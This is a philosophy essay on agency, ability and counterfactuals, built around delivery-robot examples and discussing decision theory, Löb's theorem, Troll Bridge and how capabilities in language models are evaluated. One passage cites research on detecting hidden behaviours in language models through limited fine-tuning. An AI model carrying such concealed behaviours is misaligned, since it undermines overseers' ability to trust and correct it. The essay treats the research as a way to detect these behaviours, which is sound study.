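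List argues that the sciences of behaviour need these open actions. Adding an option can change what decision theory predicts an agent will do, even if the agent never takes that option. An agent with only one option would also choose both the best and the worst one available, the same oddity Hájek notes in ethics.

C is a harder case for List than a person is, because anyone with access can read its whole state. Its code, stored state and input already describe it more coarsely than physics does. The exact voltages in its processor vary from run to run, but engineers design processors so that this variation doesn't change the ones and zeros or the output. So we can leave the voltages out, and "left" still follows from the code, stored state and input.

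We could describe C even more coarsely, as a robot that wants to deliver parcels and believes there are none on the right. This description also fits a robot that explores a random corridor one morning in twenty, so it doesn't rule out "right". But it allows "right" only because it omits C's planner, which any good theory of how C acts would include.

List could answer that a coarse description can be useful even when nothing is hidden. Dennett discusses determinism using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, where one rule fixes each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Enthusiasts can see every cell, but they still talk about "gliders", which are patterns that travel across the grid, and "eaters", which destroy gliders in four steps, because nobody could design large patterns one cell at a time. This is a good reason to use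 coarse descriptions, but it doesn't show that a glider could have escaped an eater in any sense that still holds when we consider the individual cells.

Knowles objects that List's view makes too much depend on whether behaviour has deterministic laws. If scientists discovered that it does, then on List's view agents would have no agent-level alternatives, which List thinks the behavioural sciences need. Yet the scientists would presumably carry on and try to work out the laws. C's engineers already know the law of C's behaviour, since they wrote it, and C's planner still needs a list of moves to compare. The options that decision theory uses must therefore be a different sort of possibility from List's agent-level alternatives.

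Knowles proposes to hold the external circumstances fixed and leave the agent's desires, values and aims unspecified. If we want to predict which ice cream Freddy will buy, the flavours in the van determine his options, and his tastes then determine which he picks. McCarthy treats greedy John the same way, first giving the results of his two actions and then applying his preference for money.

For the robots, the goal is what we leave out. Knowles counts mental facts outside the will, such as a person's speed at solving maths problems, as external. So the map, the list of moves and the planner presumably stay fixed along with the corridor, and the verdicts on B, C and D are the same as when we make the cut at the goal. Reading the code doesn't change them, because we leave the goal out on principle. The hypnotised walker counts as unfree, since the hypnosis is an external circumstance. But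 E has no goal to leave out, so the proposal gives it no alternatives.

### Trying, for a language model

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They identify a model with a mathematical function that takes a list of word fragments and scores every fragment that might come next. They count everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking a fragment and the random seed it uses. With all of these fixed, a language model is a deterministic program too.

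In their definition, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably over many test questions: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, then the model succeeds at it. Being "directed at the task" takes the place of trying, and it doesn't imply that the model has a will or experiences any effort. They suggest testing for it with two kinds of change to the input:

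- If a change matters to the task, the output should change.
- If a change doesn't matter to the task, the output should stay the same.

Suppose somebody asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it was trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the prompt began with an instruction to answer 57 to every question. The model still answers 57, but the answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24, so the model was trying to repeat a number, and its answer doesn't show whether it can add. A model can also pass this test and still get its sums wrong, in which case it tries to add and fails.

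Under the reliability condition, succeeding by luck doesn't count as an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random. It could produce any proof or poem that fits in its output, but it has almost no abilities worth mentioning. They set no general threshold for reliability. A model that produces hate speech in even one situation, for example, may be cause for concern.

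To evaluate a model, then, one asks it many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and finds the conditions under which the remaining attempts succeed most often. Discarding makes a large difference for models that refuse requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions, tries to answer the other ten and gets nine right. It succeeds on 9 per cent of the questions but on 90 per cent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin think training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how often its attempts succeed. They also warn that evidence from a narrow range of attempts is weak.

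Correct answers are also weak evidence of a skill if the model could have got them without it, by memorising the test or using a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions. Testers can address this by finding questions on which the shortcut and the real skill give different answers.

We can run the same test on the robots by editing their maps. C's route changes when we move the parcels on its map, but not when we repaint the corridors, so C is trying to deliver the most parcels. With a correct map it succeeds, so it is able to do it. D's route depends on battery wear and not on parcels, so D is trying to do something else. None of the changes affect what E does, so E isn't trying to do anything.

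B has the same policy as E, so it ignores every change too. By this test, B isn't trying to deliver parcels either, although its planner ranks routes only by parcel delivery. No other behavioural test could distinguish B from E. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test has this kind of limit and that it may be necessary to look inside a model. For B, reading the planner's code is enough.

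Lehrer's problem also arises here. If training worked so well that a model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. But Harding and Sharadin are inclined to say that the training had removed the ability. They suggest adapting the repair used for the dancer, so that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. This works while some randomness remains. Once we fix the input and the seed, every output has a probability of either 0 or 1, so the only available action is the one the model takes. This is the sceptic's sense of "can", which we avoid by letting the seed or the input vary.

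### Evidence from prompts, training and other tasks

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier needed a definition of capability for Codex, a language model that writes computer code. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to count as capable of a task:

- Somebody can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning, by "model surgery", or by another technique that draws on abilities already latent in the model and doesn't add new ones. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, here on much less data than its original training used.
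- The model is capable of some other task, and it needs to do the first task in order to do the other one.

Rewording a prompt is an input test, and Harding and Sharadin also allow it as a change in the background conditions. Unlike the Codex definition, theirs discards outputs that weren't attempts at the task. The Codex definition can therefore exclude a prompt that contains the answer only by requiring that the technique add nothing new.

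Success with one prompt also doesn't establish an ability with another. Codex writes more bugs after a prompt that contains buggy code, and the appendix concludes that it could have written better code in that situation. The appendix acknowledges that Codex might have been unable to do so if the buggy prompts were unlike anything in its training data, but argues that this is unlikely to matter much because the data contains plenty of poor code.

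The condition about a second task is difficult to apply without knowing how the program works. A robot that always takes the shortest route to any address could be adding distances, or it could be using a table of routes that somebody else worked out. Its behaviour alone can show that it has something that does the job of addition, but not whether that is a table. Even a robot that does add may be unable to report a sum. D's planner calculates that there are ten parcels on the right, but if D has no screen or speaker, it can't tell anyone.

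### When a change adds the ability

Fine-tuning changes the numbers stored in a model, and a program with different numbers is a different program. It is therefore unclear why the fine-tuned model's success should be evidence about the original. Harding and Sharadin agree that there are two models, but they treat the second model's success as indirect evidence about the first, provided that the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. The same problem arises for D, whose goal is part of its stored state. Saying that D could deliver ten parcels because it would with a different goal seems rather like saying that Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different. We need a rule for telling whether a change reveals an existing ability or adds a new one.

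The size of the change is the obvious criterion, and both the Codex appendix and Harding and Sharadin use it, but a small change can supply the whole answer. Changing one word of E's code, from "return left" to "return right", makes E deliver ten parcels. It would be odd to conclude that E had been able to find the richer corridor all along.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, count behaviour as within a model's practical reach only if the model can produce it within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to a huge range of texts, so they don't treat every text it could possibly produce as an ability. Under their rule, training elicits a capability when it makes reachable behaviour more frequent, and creates one when it brings new behaviour within reach.

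They use a standard formula to show how much mere reweighting can do. Let p₀ be a response's original probability, q its probability after training, and R the reward for giving it. The training penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a strength β. For any two responses *a* and *b*, the ideal result of such training satisfies

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

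Suppose the original model gives *b* a thousand times as often as *a*. The first term on the right is then about −6.9 (using natural logarithms). If β is 0.1 and *a* earns 0.7 more reward than *b*, the second term is 7, so *a* becomes slightly more common than *b*. A rare response can therefore become common without the model gaining any new ability.

This rule makes the answer depend on the budget, as Li and Liu acknowledge. An observer who samples one answer may classify the same training differently from one who samples ten thousand. The rule also doesn't help with the robots. On Monday's input, D's probability of going right is 0, so no reweighting would make it go right, and the rule would count even a change of goal as creating a capability.

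One could instead measure how much information the training has to supply. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add up the bits needed to encode the correct answer to each training example, using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. They then subtract the bits the finished model would need to encode the answers to the same number of new examples. The difference estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed.

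Suppose two programs each learn from eight examples which of four corridors is the richest. When a program gives all four corridors equal probability, the right answer provides two bits of information. The first program learns the answer from one example and makes no mistakes afterwards, so it absorbs 2 bits. The second guesses at random through all eight examples and only then gets everything right, so it absorbs 16. The two programs' scores match both before and after the examples, but the first presumably already had most of what it needed.

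The measure comes in degrees. Donoway and colleagues prove that different training methods can give different values for the same model and data, and they consider this desirable. For a single fork, though, the measure has the same problem as size, since telling E to go right takes only one bit.

A better test is to make the same change in a program that plainly lacks the ability and see whether it also succeeds. "Return right" would work as well in an empty file, so any ability E gains comes from the change. Adding "right" to a list of moves does nothing in an empty file. It works in B because B already has a planner and a correct map, so the change reveals an ability to compare corridors that B had but couldn't use. The same is true of D's new goal. If we gave E a complete planner with a map, E would succeed at every fork on the map, but so would the empty file, so the ability would clearly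 be new.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this comparison for language models, though it concerns tendencies rather than abilities. It found that training a small share of a model's parameters separates models with a hidden behaviour from models without it, and that training all the parameters does not.

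Whether a corrected map reveals an ability C already had or adds something it lacked depends on which program we compare C with. The map does nothing in an empty file but makes C go right, so by this comparison C could already choose well between corridors. The map works equally well in C and in a robot that has the same planner but no map. By that comparison, it gave C information it had lacked about where the parcels were.

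## What would have followed from the other action when the source code is known

An engineer who has C's code and Monday's map can prove that C goes left. To find out what C lost by going left, she has to compare the five parcels it delivered with the number it would have delivered on the right. She can't get that number from the "if ... then" sentences of elementary logic, which logicians call material conditionals. Because C doesn't go right, "If C goes right on Monday, it delivers 1,000 parcels" is vacuously true, like the sentences about the unheated butter, and so is the same sentence with any other number.

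Conditional probability also fails here. The probability of an outcome given an action is usually calculated as P(outcome and action) / P(action). Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that if you are certain an agent won't take an action, that action has probability 0 and the formula becomes 0/0.

Output replacement gives the engineer an answer, ten parcels, because she is outside the robot and can decide where to separate the program from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant consider a harder case, in which a program has access to its own source code and must compare its own actions. No one has made that separation for the program, and its output is another fact it might calculate.

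### The five-and-ten problem

Their main example is an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The fork has the same numbers, so imagine a sixth robot, F, with a correct map, a complete list of moves and the goal of delivering the most parcels. F knows its own code, and it picks a route by looking for proofs:

1. Search for a long but limited time for a proof of a sentence of the form "if F goes left, it delivers x parcels, and if F goes right, it delivers y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
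2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, go left.
3. Otherwise, go right.

If the search is long enough, F finds such a proof and goes left, although we would expect it to find none and go right. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a system of logic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. This is surprising because we would like a system to be able to prove that its own proofs are reliable whatever P is, but it can do this only for statements it can already prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes a famous special case: if ordinary arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

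For F, let P be the sentence "if F goes left, it delivers 5 parcels, and if F goes right, it delivers 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that F's search will reach.
2. F finds it and goes left, because 5 is more than 0.
3. F delivers 5 parcels, so the first half of P is true.
4. F doesn't go right, so the second half is true as well, vacuously.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
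6. F's logic can carry out steps 1 to 5, since it has F's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. F finds the proof and goes left.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step in it is valid. Giving F more time doesn't help, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

The problem can also affect programs with limited time. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for searches that stop at some limit *k*. If one can prove in the logic that, for every large enough *k*, a proof within the limit would make the sentence true, then such a proof exists for every *k* above some threshold. The same theorem helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If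 a program cooperates when it can prove the other player will cooperate, two copies of it will both cooperate, provided they search for long enough. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof leads F to take the worse corridor.

F's failure differs from C's in that C's map contains a false entry, whereas F has no false beliefs, since "if F goes right, it delivers 0 parcels" is true as a material conditional. An engineer who put "right" on F's motor line would still get ten parcels. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if". That seems right, although we still need an account of the counterfactual "if".

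Small changes to F don't provide one. We could have F accept any proof about what the two corridors yield, shortest proofs first, and then take the better corridor. F would go right at our fork, because there are short proofs that left yields 5 and right yields 10. But if working out what a corridor yields took a long calculation, a spurious proof could be shorter than the proof based on that calculation.

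Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent because of Löb's theorem when they allow sentences about themselves, and it proposes two logics that avoid this. Such a logic might stop F at step 6. But the engineer proved that C goes left without using Löb's theorem, and her conditionals were still vacuous.

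### Changing the algorithm in a graph or a proof

Soares and Fallenstein call a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible a counterpossible. They made two attempts to say which counterpossibles are true. The first uses a graph like Pearl's, with a node for the abstract algorithm and arrows from it to everything that runs it. For C, this means changing the algorithm's output instead of the action, so the dispatcher's forecast changes along with the robot's move.

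Someone has to draw this graph, though, and recognise that two machines run the same algorithm even if the dispatcher has rewritten C's program in another language. The dispatcher might also have no copy of C's code and instead forecast C's route from a rough model of how such robots behave. Soares and Fallenstein found no rule for whether changing C's output should change that forecast too.

Their other attempt searches for proofs instead of using the graph. The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and returns the first one for which ordinary arithmetic proves "if the program outputs this action, this outcome follows". In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, it finds no proof that either action yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

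This works when the program being studied is the procedure itself. If there were a proof that the procedure won't take some action, it would follow vacuously that taking the action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then return either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So spurious proofs don't cause bad choices here, as long as arithmetic is consistent.

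The procedure can give the wrong answer for other programs. For the program that always returns "Low", the procedure can pick "Med" as the best action although "High" is better, because "if the program returns Med, the best outcome follows" is vacuously true. The same happens with robot A, whose right corridor is too narrow. A provably goes left, so there is a proof of "if A goes right, it delivers ten parcels", and the procedure picks "right" as A's best action. We therefore couldn't use the procedure to decide whether A had failed.

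### The chicken rule and the troll

The vacuous conditionals arise because a program can prove what it will do. The chicken rule prevents this by making the program immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If F followed this rule and proved that it wouldn't go right, it would go right. So F couldn't prove this unless its logic were inconsistent.

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents an example against the rule and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. A troll who knows the agent's code will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and the agent will then get −10. In one version, the agent is certain of everything it can prove and acts on these rules:

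- If the probability that it crosses is 0, it crosses.
- If the probability that it stays is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected value, and it stays if there is a tie.

The first two rules are the chicken rule in terms of probability. The troll counts crossing because of the first rule as crossing for a dumb reason. The agent can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove "if I cross, I get −10".
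2. Then crossing has a lower expected value than staying, so I won't cross because of the third rule.
3. So if I do cross, it is because of the first rule.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if I can prove the sentence, it is true. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The agent therefore stays, certain that crossing would be a disaster. But if it had crossed because it expected to do well, the troll would not have blown up the bridge. The agent would give up the 10 points even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it no longer weighs the risk.

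Some readers thought the agent was right not to cross. In a purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent, and the agent acts only on proofs. A commenter argued that such an agent could cross only after proving its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent, so it should not cross. Demski accepts that staying is reasonable in this version, because the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe and has no way to take a calculated risk. This defense doesn't apply to the agent that uses probabilities, because it can take such a risk.

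In the comments, he compares its reasoning to a mistake in chess. A player sees that giving up her queen forces checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players give up their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she rejects the sacrifice. She should have worked out the consequences of the move before treating it as evidence that she plays badly.

The chicken rule protects a program from spurious proofs like F's but exposes it to the troll's. Another proposal accepts, as what would have happened, whichever of the conflicting claims about an untaken action has the shorter proof. The troll example began as a reply to this proposal, in the more abstract form found in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

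### Going right at random

A real robot can never be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This makes P(right) slightly more than 0 and avoids the 0/0, but it doesn't make the answer sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, and many other bad things will follow. An agent that always goes left for this reason is reasoning badly, because the damage is not evidence about where the right path leads.

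The agent could instead take each action at random now and then to see what happens. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter often used for a small number. If C did this one morning in twenty, it would soon find the ten parcels that its map leaves out. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary mornings.

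But acting at random can have different results from choosing. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose employer can read his source code. The employer might overlook a random theft, but would never hire a guard whose policy is to steal. In the dispatcher example, going right looks worse when C does it at random than it would be as a choice. Suppose the dispatcher can't foresee C's random turns, so it sends the courier every night. Whenever C explores, it finds an empty corridor and learns that going right delivers nothing. If C ordinarily chose to go right, it would deliver ten parcels every morning.

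Exploration doesn't defeat the troll either. *Troll Bridge* argues that exploring is much like the chicken rule because both force the agent to take actions it would otherwise avoid, so a troll can treat exploration as another dumb reason to cross. An agent that explores and reasons logically might cross safely for a long time, then discover the Löbian proof and stop. An agent that only learns from rewards is better off, because it will keep crossing if its initial expectations are high enough. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore treats a penalty on exploration as a less severe problem than the troll.

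### Worlds in which the impossible happens

Perhaps we should accept that π(*i*) = right is impossible and look for a theory of what would follow if it were true. Some claims about what would follow from something impossible seem better than others. For example, computer scientists don't know whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check can also be solved quickly. If every such problem could be, the encryption that protects the Internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein observe that this claim still seems right even if somebody proves that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

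Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* discusses the problem for functional decision theory, which recommends whatever it would be best for one's decision algorithm to output. Kocurek first asks whether the supposition has to be impossible. "If C's algorithm had returned 'right'" might mean "if C had used some algorithm that returned 'right'", which is possible because C might have run a different program. The supposition is impossible only if "C's algorithm" refers to the particular function π in every possible situation.

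People rarely know what algorithm they use, so Kocurek thinks they can usually take the possible reading. A robot that has read its own code may be certain that it would be running π whatever it did, in which case it can't avoid the impossible reading.

For that reading, some philosophers add impossible worlds to the usual theory of counterfactuals. A counterfactual is then true if its "then" part holds in the worlds most like ours where its "if" part holds, even if those worlds are impossible. Others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worries that such theories break the rules of probability. If we suppose that a statement and its negation are both true, each has probability 1, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

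Kocurek replies that this confuses two uses of "not". An agent supposing something impossible can use the word in a deviant way, while the theorist describing the agent's probabilities uses it in the ordinary way, with the ordinary rules. He suggests that we suppose the impossible by reinterpreting words. To suppose that π(*i*) is "right", we interpret "π" so that the sentence is true, then see what else is true on that interpretation.

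This shows that the supposition can make sense, but it doesn't settle how many parcels C lost. In the dispatcher's depot, C delivers ten if we reinterpret "π" for both the robot and the dispatcher, but none if we do so only for the robot. Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable and that there is still no full theory. Logicians are still working on such systems, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

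### No fact of the matter, or different source code

In 2020, Jessica Taylor proposed two ways to avoid impossible worlds. Her example is a robot that learns its source code, "A", and takes action X, although it believes it could have taken Y. It later runs A and confirms that the output is X. A world in which A outputs Y on the same observations would be contradictory, because anyone there could calculate that A outputs X.

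Her first alternative is that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can usefully consider material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I will get 10". They become vacuous once it knows its action. On this view, C was not mistaken to compare the two corridors on Monday, but there is no fact about how many parcels it would have delivered in the right-hand corridor.

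This makes it hard for anyone else to judge C. An engineer with a faster computer could work out C's route before C did, so the conditionals would be vacuous for her while C was still using them. Taylor herself regarded this dependence on who is reasoning as a serious drawback. The five-and-ten problem also returns if a program proves too early what it will do. Demski suggested replacing the conditionals with conditional probabilities that we take as basic rather than calculate as ratios, so that they can have sensible values even for an action with probability 0.

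Taylor preferred her second alternative, in which the source code depends on the policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy. One piece of code can't produce two policies, so its code would also have been different, say "B", and it would have seen "B" when it looked. This account contains no contradiction, and it also deals with spurious proofs, because a proof that A outputs X doesn't show what would follow from Y if the robot would then have been running B.

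A drawback is that an earlier observation then depends on a later action. If C had gone right, its programmers would have written different code, perhaps years before. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* accepts a similar consequence, that supposing a different decision requires changing the agent's past self and any predictor that had examined that self.

Demski objected that worlds with different code might differ from ours in ways unrelated to the decision. For example, a robot might have met the same fork many times and always found 10 parcels on the left. It is hard to see why anyone would write a program that goes right after that history. Perhaps such programs exist mainly in worlds where forks like this are rare and the right corridor usually holds 100 parcels. The robot would then go right because of parcels in a different world from its own.

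Demski took this further by imagining programs with a built-in exception, such as "go right if you have done so on no more than a tenth of your turns". Suppose one in ten of the worlds that produce such exceptions is much richer than the real one. A robot that went left more than about nine times in ten would match the program in one of those rich worlds, and it would go right to get what that program gets, so it could never learn simply to go left. Demski admitted that he was being loose about how such a robot would reason.

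Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is even stranger. If a program always picks the highest-scoring route and left scores highest, it is hard to imagine the same program going right. It is easier to imagine that the robot had another goal or wasn't maximising anything. The exchange made the proposal more plausible to Demski, but he still expected it to run into his problem.

He seems to be right, because Taylor's reply gives a good reason to vary the code but doesn't ensure that everything irrelevant stays the same. She also accepted that her view often leaves open which code the robot would have had. One commenter suggested making the smallest change, to a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation, and Taylor agreed that this was one way to apply her idea.

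For C, the smallest change gives a sensible answer, because the corridor stays as it was and C delivers ten parcels. But Taylor also said that adding a special exception can be a "stupid" way to change a program, and that a troll might punish it. In the dispatcher's depot, we would still have to decide whether the dispatcher's copy contains the exception.

### Judging an agent by the promises it ignores

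Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, leave the reward for an untaken action undefined. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an action, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and receives a reward. They compare the agent with a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

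- It doesn't overestimate. Over *T* rounds, the average of its estimates minus its rewards approaches 0 or less as *T* grows.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rewards minus promises over those tests, must fall without limit.

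We can apply this to C by scoring ten parcels as 1 and five as 0.5. C estimates 0.5 every morning and gets 0.5, so it doesn't overestimate. But the hypothesis "go right and you will get 1" promises more every morning, and C never tests it. The hypothesis's record therefore stays at 0, and C breaks the second condition. Testing wouldn't lower the record either, because the right corridor gives exactly what the hypothesis promises. To meet both conditions, C would have to raise its estimate to 1 and go right on almost every morning. We can therefore find fault with C without saying what would have happened on any particular morning.

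A breaks the same condition, because it has never tested the right corridor either. Even with a correct map, A would have to keep testing the corridor and getting stuck in the entrance forever, though less and less often, to satisfy the theory. We could leave the hypothesis about the right corridor out of the set, but then we would be relying on our own knowledge that the corridor is too narrow.

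The theory does better where other actions have no stable value. In Oesterheld and colleagues' Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent facing this offer can both know everything that follows from its code and always pick the option worth more. If it chooses the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, which is more than 0.5. If it chooses the risky one, that option is worth 0, which is less.

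Under the two conditions, the agent learns to take the safe option almost every time. The hypothesis "take the safe option and you will get 0.5" is always correct, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.5 or above. The agent can't average that much by taking the other option, which gives 0 whenever the agent takes it. If we changed only the agent's action, we would say that it missed a reward of 1 in every round. But no other deterministic program could have collected that reward in its place, since the offer would have referred to that program instead.

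Randomness offers another way out of such loops. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that queries an oracle about whether the machine is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs the opposite of the answer. No fixed answer can be correct, but the oracle can stay consistent by tossing a fair coin. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think that rationality requires an agent to randomise. They point out that minimising regret, the gap between the reward an agent got and the reward other actions would have brought, may require the agent to accept lower rewards.

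Because the tests needn't be random, they can also succeed where exploration failed. If the dispatcher has a copy of the robot's code and current state, it can foresee a planned test of the right corridor, so it keeps the courier at home and the robot finds ten parcels. A robot that meets the two conditions will therefore learn to go right.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agents learn to take only the closed box.

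However, their conditions apply only in the limit, so an agent can behave in any way for a thousand years and still satisfy them later. We can therefore use them to criticize C's habit of always going left, but not to work out how many parcels it lost on Monday.

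## When not doing something counts as failing to do it

C didn't go right on Monday, and it also didn't sort the mail. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses "omission" so broadly that we are all omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, also uses the word for any action or event that doesn't occur. In this sense C's omissions on Monday are endless, and almost all of them are irrelevant to an engineer.

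An omission is a failure to act only if the action was available to the agent and something called for it. C couldn't have stopped the Earth. It could have driven in circles, but neither its owner nor its own goal gave it any reason to. Going right is a better candidate for something C failed to do, but whether it counts depends on what we mean by "available" and on what called for going right.

### What called for going right

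Suppose an action counts as available to a robot if the robot would complete it when we replace the signals to its motors. Delivering ten parcels was then available to every robot except A. The table shows which robots count as failing to deliver ten parcels, depending on what called for the delivery.

| Robot | The owner's specification: "deliver as many parcels as possible" | The robot's own goal | What the robots at this depot normally do |
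|---|---|---|---|
| A | Did not fail | Did not fail | Did not fail |
| B | Failed | Failed | Did not fail |
| C | Failed | Failed | Did not fail |
| D | Failed | Did not fail | Did not fail |
| E | Failed | Has no goal | Did not fail |

A specification comes from outside the program, so we can use it to fault D and E even though neither has the goal of delivering parcels. We can also use it to excuse a robot. If the owner had ordered a machine to serve only the left corridor, B, C and E would all meet the specification, though B and C would still fail at their own goal. To judge a robot by its own goal, we have to know what that goal is, and working that out from behaviour is a separate problem.

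In the last column, no robot counts as having failed, because all five go left and so going left is normal at this depot. But the manufacturer may have sold a thousand robots of the same model elsewhere, nearly all of which take the richer corridor. By that comparison, B, C, D and E all failed. A habit can also create an expectation that nobody wrote down. If a robot had gone right every morning for a year, the people in the right-hand corridor would say it had failed them on the first morning it went left.

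### The dead plant

Philosophers usually discuss this using the example of a plant that dies of thirst. In McGrath's version (*Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, 2002), Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. Most people would say that Barry's omission caused the plant's death and Carlos's didn't. Yet the plant would have lived if either man had watered it. If that is enough for causation, Carlos's omission was also a cause, and so was that of everyone else who could have kept the plant alive. We could avoid this by denying that omissions cause anything, perhaps because no energy passes from Barry to the plant, but then we would have to say that Barry's omission didn't cause the death either.

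David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett suggested that omissions like Carlos's are causes, but that it is usually pointless to say so. McGrath replies that people do more than keep quiet about Carlos. If someone asked Alice whether he caused the death, she would say no and mean it.

McGrath considers several ways of separating Barry from Carlos and finds counterexamples to them:

- Barry is the person who would have watered the plant if anyone had. But suppose the promise came from Larry, a liar who promises to water plants because he wants to see them die. Larry's omission causes the death, even if a passing neighbour was much closer to saving the plant.
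- Barry had a moral duty to water it. But an alarm clock has no duties, and its not ringing can cause someone to be late.
- It was reasonable to expect Barry to water it. But Larry could plant evidence that Iris, who knows nothing about it, will water the plant. Her omission would still not be a cause.

McGrath's own proposal relies on what is normal, in the sense of what is supposed to happen. Barry's omission caused the plant's death if, by some standard actually in force, it would have been normal for his watering to prevent the death, had anything prevented it. The standard may come from a promise, a design, biology or a regular habit, and it need not match what usually happens. It is normal for a tadpole to become a frog, even though most tadpoles get eaten. An omission can also cause an event indirectly. If the plant's death kills an insect that feeds on it, Barry's omission caused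 the insect's death too.

Standards can conflict. Lobsters in a fishmonger's tank are in the right place by the shop's standards but not by biological ones. For an omission to count as a cause, McGrath requires only one standard by which the omitted action would have been normal. So if ten customers complain because D left their parcels in the depot, D's not going right caused the complaints, by the standard in the owner's specification. It doesn't follow that D failed at its own goal. McGrath allows even accidental regularities to set standards, so it is easy to find one for many omissions, and anyone who accuses a robot of failing still has to say which standard it missed.

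### Whether causation depends on norms

Computer scientists have added normality to causal models for similar reasons. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern repairs a definition of causation that he and Pearl had based on structural equations. He combines it with a theory of defaults, which are assumptions about how things normally are. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock developed the approach in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), where causation comes in degrees. In the plant example, we could rank situations by how normal they are. A situation in which Barry keeps his promise is more normal than what happened, while one in which Carlos flies in from Australia to water the plant is much less normal. We could then treat Barry's omission as a cause and Carlos's as a much weaker one, or as none at all.

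Machines create difficulties for this approach. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that double prevention, in which one thing stops another from preventing an outcome, provides counterexamples to two influential versions of it. For example, an electric current may hold a robot's brake open, and the brake closes when the current stops. If the current stops every evening, as it should, its absence is normal but still causes the brake to close. A rule that counted only abnormal absences as causes would miss this. McGrath's rule seems to get this simple case right, because the current is supposed to keep the brake open.

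A more general objection is that causation is a natural relation, like gravity, so it can't depend on promises and specifications. McGrath answers that many standards have nothing to do with people. Hearts are supposed to pump blood, and it is normal for two bodies to attract each other, so there could be causation by omission in a world without people. This answer doesn't help much with Barry, though, because the standard that separates him from Carlos is a promise.

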